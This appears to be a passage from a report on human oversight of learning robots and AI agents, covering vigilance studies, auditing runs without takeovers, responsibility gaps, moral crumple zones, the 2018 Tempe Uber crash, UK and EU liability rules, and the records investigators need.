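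*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests how quickly vigilance might fade when people oversee a software agent. In the study, 36 people completed short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, and in others it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail. In a third kind of task, the defect was silent, meaning that the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement.

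Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They fixed 12 of the 24 that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. A single success seems to have made people less careful again, but those 11 tasks came from only six participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole session, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (38.9 percent) as after one (40 percent).

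Participants who missed a defect had usually looked for problems. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond what the study required. In 35, their checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not see what it meant. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they had left the defect in place. A supervisor who watches the screen throughout and reports that all went well may also have missed something.

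Reviewing finished code differs from watching a moving robot, which gives a person less time to think but often more to see. None of the robot experiments described above measured how many failures the same person catches with and without a gate, so the size of the effect in interactive imitation learning is unknown.

### Auditing runs without takeovers

Training logs record human takeovers and the robot's requests for help, but not the failures that both missed. Those failures are in the runs where nobody intervened, which most teams have the least reason to review. To look for them, an auditor reviews a random sample of these runs in full.

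In an invented example, a group of robots makes 2,000 attempts in a week, 200 of them with a takeover. Reviewers check 200 of the 1,800 attempts without a takeover and find six (3 percent) in which a takeover could have prevented a failure. At that rate, there were about 54 missed failures in the week. The reviewers also check all 200 attempts with a takeover and judge that it prevented a failure in 150, came too late in 20 and was unnecessary in 30.

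$$\text{Miss rate} = \frac{54 + 20}{54 + 20 + 150} \approx 33\%$$

Only 3 percent of the quiet runs contained a miss, yet the system missed a third of all preventable failures. Using the takeover log alone would have given a miss rate of 20 out of 170, or 12 percent. Six misses in a sample of 200 quiet runs are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1.4 to 6.4 percent, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 23 to 47 percent. Even if the sample had contained no misses, the true rate in quiet runs could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

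At least part of the sample has to be random. Checking only the runs with the highest warning scores would find more failures per hour, but it would miss those where the score stayed low. The reviewers should not see the gate's score or the supervisor's notes. They should inspect the finished work as well as the video, because someone who watches the same camera view as the supervisor may overlook the same half-open cupboard door.

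Where failure is harmless, the learner can also run unsupervised while the system logs when the gate would have called for human help. Because no one interrupts the failures, the log shows what share of them the gate would have caught and how early. Zhu, Meger and Dudek collected unsupervised runs for training instead. They automatically gave the worst lateness rating to each run that ended in a crash or other termination and added those runs to the training data. On the highway task, their learner's rate of crashing or leaving the road was 34 percent with these runs and 50 percent without them. Runs collected for an audit may therefore also be useful for training.

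A team can measure how well the supervisor catches failures by planting some, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with silent defects. For example, the team can make a simulated robot put the ring on the wrong cylinder without triggering an alarm, then record how often the supervisor steps in. Repeating the test with the gate switched off would show how much she has come to rely on it. The failures to plant are those for which the gate gives no warning, because her catch rate on them determines $c$.

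Telling supervisors what they missed may also help them. Halfway through the programming study, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They checked about as often as before, but their checks led them to the defect more often. The study had no comparison group that went without the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

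## Who answers for a missed failure

An audit can establish that a takeover would have prevented a failure, but somebody still has to decide who should answer for it. That depends on who or what caused the failure, who had a duty to prevent it, and who was able to, and these are often different parties. For example, a learner that grips a part badly causes the drop but has no duties. The supervisor may have a duty to watch but no realistic chance of reacting in time. An engineer might have been able to prevent the drop by changing one number, even though that wasn't her job.

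### One dropped part under three gates

Suppose a robot arm carries a two-kilogram metal casting over a bench where a worker is sorting screws. The arm has gripped the casting by its edge. The casting tilts for four seconds, then falls and breaks the worker's finger. (All details of this accident are invented.)

Under human gating, the supervisor watches six arms on one screen. When the casting starts to tilt, she is steering another arm that has jammed. For those four seconds, she can't watch all six, as her job requires, without abandoning the jammed arm. Her employer decided that one person was enough for six arms. If she had been reading messages instead of steering, she would have been free to step in and could have prevented the injury, so the staffing level would matter much less.

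Under robot gating, the supervisor is filling in stock records in the next room and has no duty to watch the arm. As the casting tilts, the monitor's risk score climbs to 0.46, which is below the 0.50 threshold for requesting help, so the robot doesn't call. An engineer had raised the threshold from 0.40 a month earlier because supervisors complained about unneeded requests. She had a count of those requests but not of missed failures, since nobody had audited the runs in which the robot didn't call. Her change was careless, but it may have made no difference, because at 0.40 the robot would have called three seconds before the drop, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to reach the controls.

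In a hybrid scheme, the supervisor watches the arm, and a monitor can also alert her. The monitor was trained on her past takeovers. She has never taken over for an edge grip, so the monitor's score stays near zero when one occurs. After three days without an alarm, she looks at the arm only occasionally. The engineers rely on her to catch failures the monitor misses, but she relies on the monitor to alert her.

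| Person | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | How the arm usually behaves, but not the score or the threshold unless her screen shows them | Her own attention, and the arm once she takes over |
| Engineer who set the threshold | The number of unneeded requests, and the number of misses only after an audit | How readily the robot calls |
| Maker of the monitor | Which objects and failures its tests covered, but not the layout or staffing of this workplace | The warning signal, its training data and the warnings in the manual |
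| Employer | How many robots each supervisor has, how far away she sits and where the worker stands | Staffing, training, other duties and the layout of the bench |

Human gating has no threshold or monitor, so only the supervisor and the employer remain from this list. The employer could have prevented the injury in all three versions by putting a guard over the bench or keeping the arm's path away from people.

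### When nobody could have predicted the failure

The engineer and the maker could both say they never programmed the arm to grip castings by the edge. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that such excuses can be valid. In his account, it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the operating instructions usually settle who had that control. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because exploding is not part of a candle's normal operation.

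Learning machines upset this division because they change after they leave the factory. Matthias imagines a robot dog that learns by trial and error that galloping saves battery power, and then injures a small child by running into him. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched the toy on. If neither had enough control, blaming either would be unjust, and nobody would be left to answer for the injury. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap.

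A human gate gives a person control, but that may not close the responsibility gap. Matthias points out that a person can't supervise a machine that has better information than she does or acts too fast for her. He adds that if every machine could have an expert in charge of it, nobody would need the machine. This second objection is weaker during training, when the expert is needed only temporarily.

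A robot gate can create a further gap in responsibility. ThriftyDAgger recomputes its thresholds after every attempt, so perhaps nobody chose, or even saw, the thresholds it was using when the casting fell.

However, Matthias demands more foresight than responsibility normally requires. Anyone who had studied enough of the arm's runs would have known that some castings would slip, even if nobody could have known which. A bus company that skips inspections is responsible when a tyre bursts, though it couldn't have predicted which one would. The person who sets ThriftyDAgger's target rate likewise chooses the rule that produces the thresholds, and can check how many failures it lets through. Matthias dismisses this statistical knowledge because it can't rule out a particular error, but it is enough to create a duty to keep people's hands out of the way. He himself accepts that a manufacturer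 might be responsible for failing to warn buyers of a machine's dangers.

The size of the gap also depends on the training schedule. Most of the methods above retrain in rounds and leave the policy fixed between rounds, so a team can test each version before it works near people. The 96-robot system receives new policies while collecting data, which leaves less time for testing and is closer to the case Matthias described.

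### When the nearest person absorbs the blame

Matthias worries that nobody will be responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system she had little control over fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

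One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator and inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters, but early headlines blamed human error.

Elish's account of aircraft autopilots applies almost directly to robot gates. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the aircraft then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. An employer could judge a robot gate the same way, by whether it requested help before each failure. A request two seconds before the casting fell would then count as a success, and the supervisor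 who arrived too late would get the blame.

Under human gating, only the supervisor can start a takeover, so every missed failure looks like her mistake, even if she was busy steering another arm. A robot gate that doesn't request help may protect her from blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Blame went to the manufacturer, which Elish attributes partly to the technician having no way to see the malfunction and partly to the months of inquiry before the publicity. When the robot gate misses a failure, the supervisor filling in stock records is in much the same position as that technician.

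But some operators have enough control and fail to use it, and describing them as crumple zones would excuse their negligence. Elish also discusses a fatal crash of a self-driving test car, where it is hard to say whether the operator was negligent or a crumple zone.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a supervisor in a human-gated design. The table follows the timeline in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

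| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will stay in the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
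| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent manoeuvres, and relied on the operator to act during that second.

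Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show, although company rules banned phone use. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve. Vasquez could therefore probably have prevented the death by watching the road, as her job required, but not by waiting for the car to request help, because the alert came a fifth of a second before impact.

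Earlier in the trip, the car had warned her that it was handing back control, and three seconds later she took over. A single response is little evidence of her habits, but it suggests that a person can respond promptly to warnings while watching poorly.

The NTSB also examined the company's decisions:

- Test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. In autumn 2017, Uber gave both jobs to a single operator, which allowed it to run more cars.
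- Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but seldom checked the recordings. The checks it did make, from April 2017 to February 2018, caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.
- The car's built-in collision warning and emergency braking were off while Uber's software drove. In simulations by Volvo, which made the car, the braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.
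- Uber's test division had no safety department and no manager responsible solely for assessing the risks of testing on public roads.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation. The NTSB doesn't assign blame or legal liability, and US law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

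Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

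Elish was writing before the final report, which only partly supports her argument. Vasquez did have control, and she broke a rule that her training had covered, so she wasn't just absorbing blame for something she couldn't affect. Yet only she was criminally charged, although people above her had removed the second operator and left the built-in braking off. Her negligence doesn't make their decisions less important. The same pattern is likely wherever companies employ people to supervise robots, because it is much easier to prosecute someone who was filmed while distracted than the people who made a staffing decision.

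### What counts as being in control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent both problems at the design stage. They argue that meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons, requires more than a person's presence, because that person may lack the information, time or understanding to change the outcome. They propose two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

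Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. One illustration is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave the right answers for the wrong reason and would have failed on a husky in the snow. A robot gate can have the same fault. Dropping the casting breaks a finger if the worker's hand is under it, but otherwise only dents a part. A monitor that computes the same score in both cases does not track the reason that matters most, whereas an attentive supervisor easily does.

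The machine needn't do all the tracking itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane. The guard over the bench would work the same way.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. This condition can fail when the two kinds of understanding are split between people. Suppose the monitor's maker knows that its tests covered boxes but no castings, and assumes that buyers will supervise the arm properly. The supervisor knows that people will blame her for an injury, but she thinks the monitor catches everything. Neither meets the condition. The risk is greater for robot gating and hybrid schemes, where safety depends on things the supervisor may never learn. Under human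 gating, a trained supervisor can meet the condition herself if she doesn't have too many robots to supervise.

Both conditions are hard to apply. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about whose reasons a system should track, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the current account. A more practical weakness is that one well-informed engineer might satisfy the wording of the tracing condition even if she has no say over staffing and can't stop the robots. In their discussion, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want people in the chain who are able and motivated to prevent harm. For a robot-gated system, that suggests naming one person who knows the miss rate and has the authority to switch the robots off.

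### Liability before and after a request

If a machine has to signal for help, the law needs a rule for when responsibility passes to the person who receives the signal. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has such a rule for self-driving cars that sometimes need a person to take over. The Act's term for the signal is "transition demand".

While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for most offences that arise from how it drives. The company behind the self-driving system is responsible to the regulator for the driving. When the car issues a transition demand, the person keeps this immunity for a set period that must be long enough for her to take control. After that, she has a driver's legal responsibilities again, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. The car must also be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond. Under a 2018 Act,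 the car's insurer pays people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The government plans to have the full 2024 scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

The Act doesn't cover robot arms, but its rule would suit a robot gate well. The supervisor would become responsible only after she had a fair chance to act on the robot's request. In the casting accident, she needed 20 seconds to reach the controls, so a request three seconds before the drop would leave responsibility with the people who designed and ran the system.

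The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is behaving abnormally, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The Act requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but doesn't prescribe human or robot gating. An employer who relied on an exhausted supervisor or an untested monitor could therefore fall short under either design.

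These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Not every learning robot will count as high-risk.

Robot-learning researchers have paid little attention to accountability. The papers behind this report's methods mostly measure success rates and operators' time. Cai and colleagues warn about expert bias and overdependence, but they don't settle who is responsible. Zhai and colleagues define human efficiency as the improvement in the policy per unit of human labour and time. Having one floor operator watch twelve robots looks like a clear gain by that measure, but it doesn't account for whether that person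 could fairly answer for a failure at any of the twelve.

### Records an investigator would need

To assign responsibility after an accident, an investigator has to reconstruct what each person knew and could do at the time.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Signal values at every step, including steps without a request | Whether the monitor registered the problem |
| The threshold in force, with the date, author and reason for each change | Whether another setting would have led to a call, and who decided |
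| Each request, with the time, the recipient and how it reached them | Whether anyone knew that the robot needed help |
| Times of acknowledgement, arrival and first control input | Whether the supervisor had enough time |
| Who was on duty, how many robots they had and what other work | Whether the supervisor could have responded |
| Versions of the policy and monitor, with test results and known limits | What the maker and the employer knew |
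| Results of all audits, including those that found nothing | Whether anyone was looking for missed failures |

The Tempe investigation shows why such records need care. Vasquez told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but its data showed no interaction at that time. Uber couldn't document how often it had checked on operators because it had kept records only of checks that found a violation. A slight communication delay left investigators unsure whether the car had started slowing before Vasquez took the wheel, so logs for the robot and the person should share one clock. The dashboard video also made the road look darker than investigators found it at the same hour, so unless a supervisor was watching through the camera, its recording is not good evidence of what she could see.

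A hybrid scheme should also record who or what started each takeover. In Zhai and colleagues' system, the robot stops the same way whether the floor operator or the predictor started the takeover, so a log of the robot's state alone wouldn't show which one did.

Button presses are poor evidence of attention. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described approving an agent's actions without examining them. A supervisor who clicks "all clear" every ten minutes may be doing the same. Cameras and eye trackers would reveal more, but they collect evidence mainly about the supervisor. If her employer films her all day but keeps no record of who approved assigning six robots to each person, she will probably take the blame for a missed failure.

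In the robot-gated version of the casting accident, a basic log would contain the score of 0.46, the threshold of 0.50 and the name of the engineer who had raised the threshold. On that evidence, she would look responsible for the injury. But the investigator would see from the supervisor's past response times that the old threshold wouldn't have saved the worker's finger either. The investigator would then have to ask why the employer let the arm carry castings over an occupied bench when the nearest help was 20 seconds away.
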